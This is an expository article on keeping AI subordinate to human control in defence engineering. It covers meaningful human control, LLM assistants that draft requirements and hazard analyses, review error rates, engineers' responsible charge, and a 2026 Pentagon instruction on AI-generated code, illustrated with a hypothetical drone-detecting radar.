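# Keeping AI subordinate to human control in defence engineering

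## What it means for AI to be a subordinate tool

Armed forces and their suppliers use artificial intelligence (AI) to design complex systems and to run them. Engineers use it to draft documents and code. It also runs inside the finished systems, where it sorts sensor data, recommends actions or guides weapons. Many engineers, military organisations and humanitarian bodies hold that AI should remain a subordinate tool in both roles, meaning that it proposes or carries out work within authority that a person has given it and can withdraw.

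In defence, "AI" covers systems with uses ranging from target recommendation to logistics and office paperwork. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys these uses and argues that a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. Two kinds come up constantly in arguments about human control. A decision-support system recommends or ranks options but leaves the choice to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

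### Authority, accountability and ethical limits

The principle has three requirements: authority, accountability and ethical limits. A system can meet one while violating another. Authority means that a person decides what the system does. Accountability means that a named person answers for the result. Ethical limits rule out some acts and uses, whatever the user orders. These limits can conflict with the user's authority, because a tool that will not carry out certain orders is not wholly subordinate to the user.

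Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes two senses of answering for a result: being a fit target for blame or sanction, and being able to explain and justify what happened. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation may be easy to blame but unable to explain it.

Supporters of the principle argue that if machines decide, it may become impossible to hold anyone responsible for a wrongful death, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. The law of armed conflict also calls for judgements about who is a combatant and how much harm to civilians an attack can justify, and supporters think people should make those judgements. Some hold that letting a machine decide whether someone lives or dies violates human dignity, however good the machine is. Others point out that present machines are too unreliable.

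### Where AI enters a system's life

Systems engineering is the discipline of specifying, designing, integrating and testing a large system over its whole life. The ISO standard for the field (ISO, 2023) lists fourteen technical processes, from mission analysis to disposal, and lets engineers choose their own life-cycle model. A hypothetical radar that protects an air base against small drones can illustrate the main stages.

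The base needs a defence against the cheap drones that keep flying over its runway, because one of them could carry explosives. Engineers turn that need into requirements, which are testable statements of what a system must do or how well it must do it. They might require that the radar shall detect a drone the size of a dinner tray at five kilometres nine times out of ten, and that it shall raise no more than two false alarms a day. In design, the engineers choose an antenna, a signal processor, a classifier (software that sorts each contact into a category) and an operator's console, which they connect to a launcher for small interceptor missiles.

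The team then tests the system. Verification checks that it meets its requirements, so the team flies drones over a test range and counts the detections. Validation checks that it meets its users' real need. The radar could pass verification but fail validation if, for instance, two false alarms a day were enough to make a tired crew stop trusting it. Operation covers the years that follow, including repairs, software updates and new types of drone.

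AI can appear in two places in this example. While the engineers work, an AI assistant may draft requirements, write code or suggest tests. This assistant is often a large language model, an AI model that is trained on text and can write and analyse text and code. In the finished radar, the classifier is also AI. The engineers trained it on recorded echoes to label every contact "drone", "bird" or "light aircraft".

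In a working group briefing, the International Council on Systems Engineering uses AI4SE for AI that benefits systems engineering and SE4AI for systems engineering that benefits AI systems (INCOSE, 2025). Both terms are settled in the profession, and the US Army and the Systems Engineering Research Center, a university-based centre that works for the Department of Defense, held their sixth joint workshop under both names in September 2025 (SERC, 2026). SEBoK, the field's reference work, already describes AI4SE in a way that keeps AI subordinate. Its *Artificial Intelligence* article refers to improving "human-driven engineering practices" and gives the goal as augmented intelligence.

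Human control works differently at the engineer's desk and at the radar. An engineer can spend a week on a draft requirement, ask a colleague about it and reject it, while a radar operator may have ten seconds to decide. But a mistake at the desk affects more systems. If an assistant drafts the line "the classifier shall be correct 95 per cent of the time" and nobody asks under what conditions, the omission affects every radar the factory builds to that requirement. Szajnfarber (2025), in *SERC Perspective*, makes the related point that SE4AI applies to AI4SE too, meaning that the engineers' own assistant is an AI system that somebody has to specify and test.

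### In the loop and on the loop

Military writers usually describe human control by a person's place in a "loop" of decision and action. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. The radar labels a contact "drone", but the launcher does not fire until the operator presses a button. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it, so the launcher would count down and fire unless the operator cancelled. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, adds "off the loop" for systems that nobody can guide or override after deployment.

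These terms describe a person's place in the process, but not what the person knows or has time to do. A human in the loop might press the button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, therefore insist that the operator have enough time and awareness of the situation. Without them, they warn, the operator becomes a scapegoat for design faults. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, can also turn an approval step into a formality.

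The problem is older than AI. In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, Umbrello (2021) retells an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof in which a fighter pilot attacks a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. Planners have already chosen the target, supplied its coordinates and estimated the harm to civilians. The pilot flies within range, the onboard computer suggests when to release the weapon, the pilot authorises it, and the GPS-guided bomb steers itself to the target. The pilot is in the loop but cannot see the target. Umbrello concludes that one should look for control in the whole organisation, where it is spread over many people and mostly exercised before take-off. That seems right as a description of how air forces work, though it makes it harder to meet the requirement that a named person be accountable.

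### Tracking and tracing

Richard Moyes of the non-governmental organisation Article 36 coined "meaningful human control" when he urged the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. The phrase describes a kind of control that merely having a button to press does not give. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) later gave the fullest philosophical account of it. The paper builds on a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. When someone acts from a phobia, the mechanism does not respond to reasons, and when someone acts because of brainwashing, the mechanism is not their own. The paper extends the mechanism to include machines and derives two necessary conditions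 for meaningful human control.

Tracking is the condition that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. To say what responding amounts to, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if things were otherwise. For the radar it comes to a pair of conditionals:

- if a contact were not a drone, the radar would not label it a drone;
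- if it were a drone, the radar would label it one.

Both must hold over a wide range of situations, including ones the engineers never recorded. No classifier is perfect, so somebody also has to set a minimum reliability. The system must also respond to people's reasons as well as the facts. If the commander learns that an air ambulance will cross the area tonight, the launcher must change what it does.

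A high test score does not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that was very successful at telling wolves from huskies. It turned out to be detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracing is the condition that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. They need not be at the controls when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, yet we trace the crash back to the decision to drink before driving.

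An air base's radar can fail as a subordinate tool even with a human in the loop. Suppose the engineers recorded most of their drones over an inland test range and most of their light aircraft near a coastal airfield. The classifier learns to rely on the faint echo of waves to identify aircraft, and nobody notices. It passes verification because the test recordings come from the same two places. The air force then installs it inland, where there are no waves, and a student pilot strays towards the runway. The screen shows a red symbol and the word "drone", and the operator, who has eight seconds to respond, presses the button.

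Tracking failed because the label depended mostly on the surroundings and little on what was in the air. The commander had a strong reason not to kill civilian pilots, but that reason had no effect on what the screen showed. Tracing failed because different people had the knowledge and the responsibility. The programmers knew where the recordings came from but assumed that the commander would decide when to trust the label. The commander knew that she was responsible for the missiles, but a short briefing had left her believing that the classifier worked everywhere. The operator knew neither the limits of the software nor what was in the sky, and adding a second operator with a second button would not have helped. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this same split between programmers and commanders as a case in which nobody satisfies tracing.

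Suppose a commander, seeking an advantage, uses a weapon that she knows cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that this attack satisfies both of their conditions for meaningful human control, because the weapon serves her reasons, though they are wrong, and the attack can be traced directly to her. A war crime can therefore be committed under meaningful human control. Such control supports the claims about authority and accountability, but ethical limits have to come from another source.

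### From a vague term to design properties

The most common complaint about meaningful human control is that nobody says what it requires. Wood finds that the founding texts often leave this open, and that some versions amount to a "ban in disguise". If a person must directly control every individual attack, missile-defence systems that have to react faster than people can are already forbidden. The UN talks on autonomous weapons now use the working phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Kozlovski, who is sympathetic to the idea of meaningful human control, concedes that tracing is loose about what it means to understand a system. It doesn't specify whether someone must know how the classifier works inside or only how the radar usually behaves. The framework leaves this open on purpose so that it can fit different settings, but this gives little help to an engineer who needs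 a testable requirement.

Wood also objects to tracking itself, arguing that a thermostat is under its owner's control although it cannot respond to moral reasons. If the owner forgets to turn up the heating for a visiting colleague whose illness makes cold rooms dangerous, we blame the owner's memory and do not say that the thermostat was out of control. The objection works against the passages in which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven fault weapons for being unable to follow legal reasoning. It is weaker against the condition as they define it, because they count the operators and the interface as parts of the system that has to respond.

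The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. Wood wants people to set limits of place, time and target in advance. For example, an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer should not be used near building sites. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise suggest adapting the surroundings to the machine, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes. Either approach would have saved the student pilot. The air force could have closed the airspace around the base to civil traffic, or used the radar only in the conditions in which its engineers had tested it.

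Several researchers have tried to turn the idea into something engineers can build. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) aimed to clear up an ambiguity in the account so that designers could apply it. The most concrete attempt is *Meaningful human control* (2021), by Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, including van den Hoven. They propose four properties, which would change the radar as follows.

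- An explicit moral operating domain sets out where the system can work and where it ought to. The launcher's link to the radar would stay off outside tested terrain and closed airspace.
- People and software need compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. The operator would know what the word "drone" rests on, and the software would raise its alarm early enough for a human being to act on it.
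- People need ability and authority to match their responsibility. Eight seconds and a red symbol do not give an operator the ability to judge, so the designers must add a camera and more warning time, or the air force must stop treating the operator as the one who answers for the shot.
- Explicit links must connect what the system does to decisions by people who knew they were responsible. A log would show who accepted the training recordings, who approved the radar for inland use and who switched it on.

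Van Diggelen and colleagues, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise while it is happening. Prior control leaves time to think but relies on older information, while real-time control uses current information but leaves less time to think. They therefore recommend settling as much as possible in advance and keeping the last moments for corrections. Under their rule, people make every moral decision, but machines may carry out a decision that a person has already made. A guided torpedo that hits the ship its crew chose fits the rule. An unmanned boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is much harder to judge by it, and they admit that no clear line separates the two cases.

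Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think a system that wholly lacks one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that a system with all four might still fall short. They leave open how much of each property is enough. Kozlovski adds that reasons do not always favour one best action. If a contact is probably a drone and possibly a person, both firing and waiting may be defensible, and a designer told to make the system "respond to the relevant reasons" would not know which to build in. The radar still needs an alarm threshold, and an engineer has to write that number into the requirements, or accept the one an assistant has drafted, long before any operator uses the radar.

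## AI assistants that draft requirements and system models

Numbers like the radar's alarm threshold usually come from text in someone else's document. Engineers read customer requests, safety standards and manuals for older systems line by line, sometimes thousands of pages, to find out what the new system has to do. They then reword what they find, decide which part of the system has to meet each requirement, draw models of how the parts fit together and work out how the whole system could cause harm. Language models can now draft all of this. The assistant remains a subordinate tool only if a person checks its drafts, and each kind of draft needs a different check.

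### From a document to a hazard analysis

To extract requirements, software first splits the document into short passages, and the model labels each one as containing a requirement or not. It may also separate functional requirements, which define what the system must do, from non-functional ones, which set its performance, safety or reliability. Suppose the air base's request includes a complaint that crews must walk out to the mast to reset the old radar after heavy rain. The sentence contains no "shall", but it implies that the new radar should withstand rain and that crews should be able to reset it from indoors. If the model skips the sentence, its list won't show that anything is missing, so the engineer has to check at least a sample of the document's pages for requirements the model missed.

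An assistant can also rewrite existing requirements. INCOSE's published rules for writing requirements ban vague words such as "several" and escape clauses such as "if possible". An assistant might rewrite "the radar shall detect small drones well before they reach the runway" as "the radar shall detect a drone 30 centimetres across at a range of three kilometres". The new requirement is better by the rules, but it may be wrong, because nobody at the base chose three kilometres. The engineer has to trace every number, unit and condition to a source or to a person who decided it.

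Allocation assigns each requirement to the subsystems that must meet it. An assistant may allocate the limit of two false alarms a day only to the classifier, because the requirement appears to be about classifying contacts. But the signal processor determines which echoes reach the classifier, and its designers will not design for the limit if they never receive it. When reviewing an allocation, the engineer should look hardest at the subsystems that the assistant left out.

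Engineers record the structure and behaviour of a system in models, often in SysML, a standard notation that software can read. At the workshop that SERC and the US Army held in September 2025, Sebastian Völkl of the software company Dalus led a session in which a language model extracted more than 30 requirements from a sample specification and built a model from them. A validator then flagged breaches of the notation's grammar, but it could not check whether the model described the right system. At the same workshop, Erin Smith Crabb of the contractor Leidos had AI models do the reverse, turning state diagrams into plain logical statements. Engineers found the statements useful, but the AI models struggled with decision gates and reversed transitions. If an arrow takes the radar's launcher from "safe" to "armed" when it should run the other way, the diagram is still grammatically valid,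 so a grammar check would miss the error. Someone has to go through the diagram state by state and work out what each event would do.

The last kind of draft is a hazard analysis. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a widely used method, treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and draws a diagram of who or what controls what. The analyst then asks how each control action could be unsafe: a controller might fail to give it, give it when it is dangerous, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. The last step is to look for causes. A language model can fill in a table of unsafe actions for the command "fire" in about a minute. But in the case of the student pilot, the cause was where the engineers had recorded their training echoes, which an assistant that had read only the radar's specification could not have known. The reviewer should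 check the control diagram first, because every later entry depends on it, and then ask operators and test crews what is missing from the table.

### The CurieLM study

Some of the few published figures on how much time this saves come from a nuclear project. Bourdon, Rodriguez and colleagues tested extraction, rewriting and allocation on the design of a plant that makes reactor fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides (*Transforming Systems Engineering in Nuclear Projects with Generative AI*, 2025). They work for Assystem, the engineering company that developed the workflow. Their assistant, CurieLM, is a version of Mistral 7B, a small language model, with extra training on nuclear texts.

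A language model first wrote a design specification from international safety guidance and public documents about an existing plant. One systems engineer then worked through the resulting 16 pages by hand, while a parallel run used CurieLM. In the assisted run, the engineer accepted or rejected each requirement that CurieLM proposed, chose which writing rules it should apply, and then either took its new wording or kept the original. To allocate requirements to systems, CurieLM processed them one at a time. It listed the top-level systems that the requirement affected, gave an explanation, and did the same for their subsystems, down to the lowest level. The engineer reviewed the result as a grid. A weakness of this procedure is that if CurieLM misses a top-level system, it never checks that system's subsystems.

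| Step | By hand | With CurieLM | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 8.5 hours | 1 hour | 88% |
| Reformulation | 16 hours | 2 hours | 87% |
| Modelling and allocation | 7.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 66% |

These rows add up to 32 hours by hand and 5.5 hours with the assistant, nearly a sixfold gain. But Bourdon and colleagues put the gain at two or three times in their discussion, and say CurieLM saved no time on some tasks because the engineer had to rework all of its output. They do not explain the discrepancy.

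The quality figures are harder to interpret. Of the 94 requirements CurieLM proposed, 56 were approved and 38 discarded, and 26 needed rework. The comparison list held 159 requirements, of which 73 were kept. It is unclear whether the engineer compiled that list, because the study also describes it as the output of a separate extraction tool. CurieLM also tended to combine several requirements into one. A single item covered the colours and shapes that identify containers, access for inspection, the shipping of plutonium oxide and the amount of storage space, so a tester could not pass or fail it as a whole. CurieLM may have had fewer requirements approved because it combined them, or because it missed some, and the study does not distinguish between the two.

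For the rewriting step, the team began with twenty INCOSE rules and dropped those that led CurieLM to stray too far from the source, which the team counted as hallucination. The dropped rules included those that require the writer to name whoever is responsible for an action, to state units and to list each member of a group. All three may call for information that the original sentence lacks, and a model that has to supply it is likely to make it up. The 87 per cent saving therefore comes from rules that an editor can mostly satisfy by changing words, and an engineer still has to find the missing facts.

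The abstract reports a gain in quality, based on feedback from requirements engineers, but the discussion rates the AI's results as generally less precise and lower in quality than the engineer's. It concludes that someone must verify the results, and perhaps rework them, before a project can use them. The numbers fit the discussion better than the abstract. The study is good evidence that drafting gets faster, but much weaker evidence about quality, since it rests on one engineer, one short document and a test by the tool's own developer. Mistral 7B is also far weaker than the models that engineers can use in 2026, which probably make fewer of these mistakes.

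### Comparisons with expert work

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, built free software in which language models carry out parts of a hazard analysis. They tested it on real STPA models made by requirements engineers and researchers, and report high accuracy and savings in engineers' time. These results are encouraging for the routine parts of the method. However, agreement with an existing analysis shows only that a model reproduces the hazards experts found. Much of the reason for doing the analysis is to find hazards that experts have missed, and this comparison cannot reveal those the model missed too.

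The evidence suggests that AI-drafted requirements look better than they are. In the June 2026 issue of INCOSE's practitioner magazine, *INSIGHT*, Paul Wach, Alejandro Salado and Brad Philipbar describe a 2026 comparison by García Alarcia, Golkar and Salado. It found that requirements written by language models resemble human ones on the surface, but need careful scrutiny to reveal subtle differences in quality. Wach, Salado and Philipbar add that older AI tools had visible limits and needed explicit validation, whereas fluent text seems authoritative, which encourages people to adopt it with less validation.

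In the same issue, Zoe Szajnfarber, Tom McDermott and Valerie Sitterle review work across the SERC network. Tools that check requirements have done well, but tools that generate them have tended to produce first drafts without enough context, and fixing those drafts takes more expertise than someone used to writing from scratch might expect. The three do not expect this to last. They note how quickly language models changed programming, where there was a huge amount of public code to learn from, and predict that writing requirements and building system models will also change, sooner than most engineers think.

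### How many errors survive review

A short formula shows why faster drafting and even better drafting can leave a project worse off. Let *n* be the number of requirements, *e* the share that contain an error, and *d* the share of those errors that reviewers detect. The number of errors left after review is

*n* × *e* × (1 − *d*).

If a draft of 1,000 requirements for the radar has an error rate of 3 per cent, it contains 30 errors. Three remain if reviewers catch 90 per cent of them, and 12 remain if reviewers catch 60 per cent.

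If a better assistant halves the error rate, the draft will contain 15 errors. Reviewers who still catch 90 per cent of them will miss one or two. But if the reviewers come to trust the assistant and catch only 60 per cent, 6 errors will remain, twice as many as before the improvement. A project that measures only the quality of the drafts would not detect this increase. To leave no more errors than before, the reviewers would have to catch at least 80 per cent.

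Reviewers may become worse at detecting errors because of automation bias and because drafts with few errors give them little practice in finding them. They may also have little time to check each item. If the engineer in the CurieLM study had spent the whole hour of assisted extraction on checking, each of the 94 proposals would have received about 38 seconds.

The formula omits any requirement that the assistant never extracted. Such a requirement is not among the *n*, so even perfect reviewers of the list would miss it. The formula also counts a misspelt unit and a missing safety interlock as one error each. And it treats *d* as a fixed number, although some errors are much easier to see than others. Reviewers are more likely to notice a vague word than a precise, plausible but wrong range of three kilometres.

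Teams can estimate *d* instead of assuming it. They could plant 20 known errors in a batch and count how many the reviewers find. If the reviewers find 14, *d* is about 70 per cent, and about 9 of the radar's original 30 errors would remain after review. Using a second language model as the checker is cheaper, but it may miss the same errors as the first. Matthew Kuan Johnson, then chief of responsible AI at the US Department of Defense, told the SERC workshop that his office uses language models as judges to help validate and score tests. He warned that using them in place of the evaluation itself brings methodological risks.

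### Advice from NASA, SERC and INCOSE

*Human-Centric Digital Engineering*, a 2026 paper by Terry Hill and Patricia Nicoli, describes AI as an assistant, not a decision-maker, and summarises the division of labour as "AI suggests, Humans Decide". Hill manages NASA's digital engineering programme and Nicoli is his deputy, so the paper shows how the programme's leaders think, but it is not a NASA directive.

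One example is a small bracket that designers wanted to be light, and stiff enough to avoid resonating with launch vibrations. A conventional machined design weighed 0.080 pounds. Optimisation software proposed a shape that people might not have tried, which weighed 0.021 pounds and still met the vibration target. People decided what was worth making, and engineers also produced a version that was easier to machine. It weighed 0.030 pounds and beat the target by an even wider margin.

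Brackets are easier to check than requirements, however. An engineer can weigh a bracket and calculate how it will vibrate, whatever software drew it, but no comparable test shows that a list of requirements is complete. In Hill and Nicoli's other example, which is closer to requirements work, their team had language models draft operating procedures for new engineering software. This saved months of labour and brought up good practices that the team had not considered. The team treated the text only as a draft and remained responsible for verifying and validating it.

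Hill and Nicoli recognise that "humans decide" can become true in name only. They worry that time pressure, money pressure or apathy will lead people to gradually let the machine decide, and that some users understand too little of the underlying theory to tell a right result from a wrong one. They want organisations to label AI-made content with its assumptions and origin, and to train staff to override AI outputs and feed corrections back. They apply the labelling rule to their own paper, disclosing in a footnote that a language model wrote the abstract.

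The SERC workshop came to a similar view. According to its summary, which Google's Gemini partly wrote, engineers will build fewer models themselves and will increasingly direct the joint work of people and AI, with checkpoints at which a person validates the software's output. At the workshop, Melissa Bradshaw of Lockheed Martin described an internal assistant that gives engineers a head start on requirements and test cases, and said the company had measured savings in time and cost as well as better quality. Henock Legesse of NASA presented a system that looks for broken links between requirements, with confidence scores and a filter for invented answers. Bryce Huffman of George Washington University was more sceptical. He reviewed research on language models that search and summarise literature, and found that vendors often claimed more than the evidence supported and that the field had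 no shared definition of acceptable performance. Without such a definition, a buyer can hardly compare one assistant with another, or with an engineer.

The most practical guidance is "Twenty Tips for Using Generative AI in Systems Engineering", by Ray Madachy, Dan O'Leary, Tom McDermott and Sinan Bank, in the June issue of INCOSE's magazine. INCOSE states that the magazine carries the authors' opinions and not necessarily its own, so the tips are non-binding expert advice. Several of them relate directly to the error formula.

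- Engineers should write down constraints and acceptance criteria before asking for a draft, and let the assistant ask questions first, because it otherwise fills gaps with assumptions. This lowers *e*.
- They should spend more time verifying than generating, and measure false positives and false negatives on small samples before they scale up. This protects *d* and puts a number on it.
- They should hand calculations, simulations and traceability checks to conventional software that gives the same answer every time.
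- They should not rely on the assistant's stated confidence. An assistant that reports 90 per cent confidence is not necessarily right nine times in ten.
- They should record what they asked, which sources they supplied, what came back, what they accepted or rejected, and who made the final decision.

The last tip matters for accountability because it ties each requirement to a person. If somebody later asks why three kilometres is in the radar's specification, the record will show whether an engineer chose the figure or merely accepted it.

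### Responsible charge

American engineering law already has a concept for the duty these recommendations describe, called "responsible charge". A state-licensed engineer puts a personal seal on plans and reports, and may seal only work over which he or she has had responsible charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as active engagement from conception to completion, in which the engineer makes the engineering decisions personally or supervises and controls the people who make them. An engineer who only reviews finished drawings does not meet this definition.

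The society's Board of Ethical Review applied the idea to AI in Case 24-2, NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In the board's scenario, an environmental engineer has to deliver a report on a groundwater contaminant and design documents for the same site. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts has retired. The engineer uses AI tools for both, checks the report thoroughly against professional journals, and gives the design only a cursory look. The client then finds that the design has misaligned dimensions and lacks safety features required by local regulations.

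The board did not object to the use of AI as such. It held that the report stayed under the engineer's direction and control because the engineer had checked it thoroughly. But the engineer had also uploaded the client's private information to an open tool without permission and left out technical citations, so the board judged the work on the report partly unethical. It judged the design work unethical because the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the documents.

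These two findings are a little hard to reconcile with the definition. If reviewing a finished document is not enough, it is hard to see why a report drafted by software and then checked by an engineer should pass. The board responds by comparing the software to an intern. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints for the solution, questions the result, and accepts it only after understanding it. The comparison helps, but an intern can usually say where a number came from, whereas an engineer who asks a language model for an explanation has to check that explanation too.

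The board's reasoning suggests that an engineer using AI to draft requirements should do more than accept or reject each proposal in a list. The engineer should also choose the source documents, decide what the system is for, and settle the values that the sources leave open. The board was less clear about disclosure. It found no general duty to tell a client about AI unless the contract requires it, but held in the same opinion that the AI's contribution in this case warranted disclosure.

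State regulators have begun to write such expectations down. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors holds engineers completely responsible for their work, however much an AI system contributed. It also requires detailed records, including input and output data, to demonstrate responsible charge. Training slides from the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026) set out the underlying rule that the engineer must have full professional knowledge of the work, authority to change or reject it while it is in progress, and the ability to answer questions about engineering decisions.

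Kozlovski distinguishes somebody to blame from somebody who can explain, and this rule requires both. It also resembles the tracing condition for meaningful human control, since one person must understand the work and accept responsibility for it. Defence projects cannot assume the rule applies, because many states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from holding a licence. The people who specify a radar may therefore never seal a document, and responsible charge would apply to them only if their employer or a contract required it.

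### Whether reviewers can keep their skill

All of this assumes that the engineer can tell a good requirement from a bad one. Engineers have traditionally learned this by writing requirements, having colleagues criticise them, and seeing what later went wrong in testing. If assistants write the drafts, the next generation of engineers may review work they never learned to do. *d* would then fall slowly over a career, without any single decision causing it.

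Daniel Selva of Texas A&M University reviews experiments in the June magazine on design exploration, in which engineers compare many candidate designs to find good ones and learn why they are good. In an early study, nine engineers from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory designed groups of satellites with an AI assistant called Daphne. The engineers and Daphne together found better designs than either did alone, but the engineers scored lower on a test of what they had learned about the problem. In another study, on truss design, more automation again led to better designs and less learning.

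Selva's review also includes results that show the opposite. In a different satellite task, participants who used the assistant more also learned more. An assistant that adapted to the engineers' goals and helped them test hypotheses improved their learning, though their designs got worse. In a study of 22 people, novices seemed to benefit from more explanation and interaction, while experts needed less. Telling people to aim for learning also helped them learn, but again they performed somewhat worse. The effect on learning therefore depends on how the assistant works and on what the engineer is trying to do.

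These experiments make the worry plausible but don't settle it. They were small, and several of the tasks lasted only 10 to 30 minutes. They also measured what people learned about one design problem, rather than the loss of a professional skill over ten years.

Szajnfarber, McDermott and Sitterle make the usual argument that the skills of an effective systems engineer, such as critical thinking, dealing with stakeholders and deciding under uncertainty, will become more valuable as software takes over lower-level tasks. This is probably right about what employers will need, but it doesn't explain where new engineers will get those skills if their predecessors got them by drafting requirements. In the NSPE case, the engineer had relied on a mentor for years and turned to software when the mentor retired. The board observed that AI cannot replicate the critical discussion and mentorship that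 responsible charge involves.

Hill and Nicoli suggest deciding which work to hand over by separating effort that builds understanding, which an organisation should encourage, from effort wasted on clumsy tools, scattered files and inconsistent terms, which it should cut. Retyping 1,000 requirements into a modelling tool clearly belongs in the second group. Rewriting them is harder to classify, because an edit can build understanding. To replace "well before they reach the runway" with a number, an engineer has to ask how fast a drone flies and how long the crew needs to react.

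A project could therefore have its engineers, especially new ones, draft a sample of requirements by hand before they see the assistant's version. They would keep practising, and comparing the two versions would expose requirements the assistant had missed, which reviewing its list cannot do. Drafting by hand would also use up some of the time the assistant saved.

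## The Pentagon's 2026 rule for software written with AI

Language models now write a lot of the code that implements engineers' requirements. The US military's rule for such code is in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), Instruction 8430.01 of the Department of War (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed it on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September. The instruction allows AI to write almost any code, but developers are responsible for all of it, and a person must approve changes to the most critical functions.

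### What the instruction requires

The instruction applies to every organisation in the department, including the military services. It covers software throughout its life, whatever the programme costs. Research projects and prototypes are exempt until they move into acquisition or operational use. Organisations can apply for exceptions. Contractors would presumably come under the rule through their contracts.

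Most of the document is about speed. It tells teams to release software often, automate as much testing as they can and make decisions at the lowest practical level. It also encourages them to use AI. In February 2026, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, the department had already asked companies for commercial AI coding tools that it could deploy to all its developers. The rule therefore has to work for many people producing a lot of code. Its main conditions follow.

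- AI-generated code counts as "unverified input". It must go through the same or similarly rigorous review and security testing as code that people write by hand.
- Developers and their teams remain "fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of code that AI generates or modifies.
- A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. For other changes, each organisation sets the level of review according to risk.
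- Non-public code, schematics and documents may go only into AI services that run on the department's own systems and have its approval. For work on the department's own software, the supplier must guarantee by contract that it will not share the data or train outside models on it, and the department must be able to audit how people use the service.
- Each project must record the models, versions and significant datasets that it used to generate or test its software.

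### A change to the launcher, from prompt to release

Suppose the air base with the drone-detecting radar wants to add timed no-fire zones to its missile launcher. This would change fire control, the software that works out where to aim and whether the launcher may fire. If air traffic control announces that an air ambulance will cross the area between 21:00 and 21:30, the operator should be able to enter the route and times. The software should then block the launcher from firing into that corridor while the ambulance is there.

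A developer describes this function to an AI assistant. She cannot use a public chatbot, because the launcher's code is non-public. The department's cybersecurity officials must check and approve the assistant before she uses it, and auditors must be able to examine her use of it later. The instruction requires a record of the model but not of her prompt, so an investigator might learn which model wrote the code but not what she asked for. *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain*, department guidance from Code.mil, does recommend that teams version, audit and protect prompts as they do code.

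The assistant returns 80 lines of code and a set of tests, and the code contains an error. Air traffic control gives times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), but the code reads them as local time. The base is three hours ahead of UTC, so the launcher would close the corridor three hours early and reopen it before the ambulance arrived. The developer is the first to check the code. She runs the tests, and they pass because the assistant wrote them on the same assumption. The instruction requires people to review AI-written tests as well as AI-written code, so she should not treat the pass as proof that the code is correct.

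The change then goes to a reviewer. A no-fire zone is plainly safety-critical, so the rule requires a human in the loop. The reviewer must look for security vulnerabilities, safety implications, logical errors and subtle bugs, among other things. But the rule doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the developer, or to know anything about air traffic. An excellent programmer might find no fault with these 80 lines, because their only error is to break a convention that appears nowhere in the code.

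An AI reviewer might miss the error too. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on planted errors of this kind. In one, software called for aircraft maintenance only when both flight hours and flight cycles had passed their limits, when either should have been enough. The AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the errors, depending on how obscure the convention was and which family of models did the reviewing. The experiments were small, but they support having somebody who knows fire control and the base's procedures review the change, a precaution the instruction omits.

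Next, automated tools scan the code for known weaknesses, feed it malformed inputs, list its components and record how the team built it, so that nobody can tamper with it unnoticed. These tools are good at finding common security flaws but would probably miss a wrong time zone. Contractor and government testers then check that the launcher meets its technical requirements, and operational testers try it in realistic missions. The operational testers are probably the last people who could catch the error before release, and only if an exercise includes a genuine flight announcement.

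Finally, an authorising official decides whether the evidence justifies running the software. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* reports that the department is piloting AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for parts of this process. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in the article that generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks that now require people to type out huge documents. This could save a lot of tedious work, but it could also leave the official relying on an AI summary of tests that another AI wrote.

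### Who answers for the error

If the launcher fired on the ambulance, the developer and her team would be accountable. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took the instruction to suggest that personnel could be "on the hook" if things go badly. However, the section on AI sets no penalty and does not single out one person. Its phrase "developers and development teams" could include everyone who worked on the launcher's code, and under the same paragraph, using AI does not absolve the government of responsibility either.

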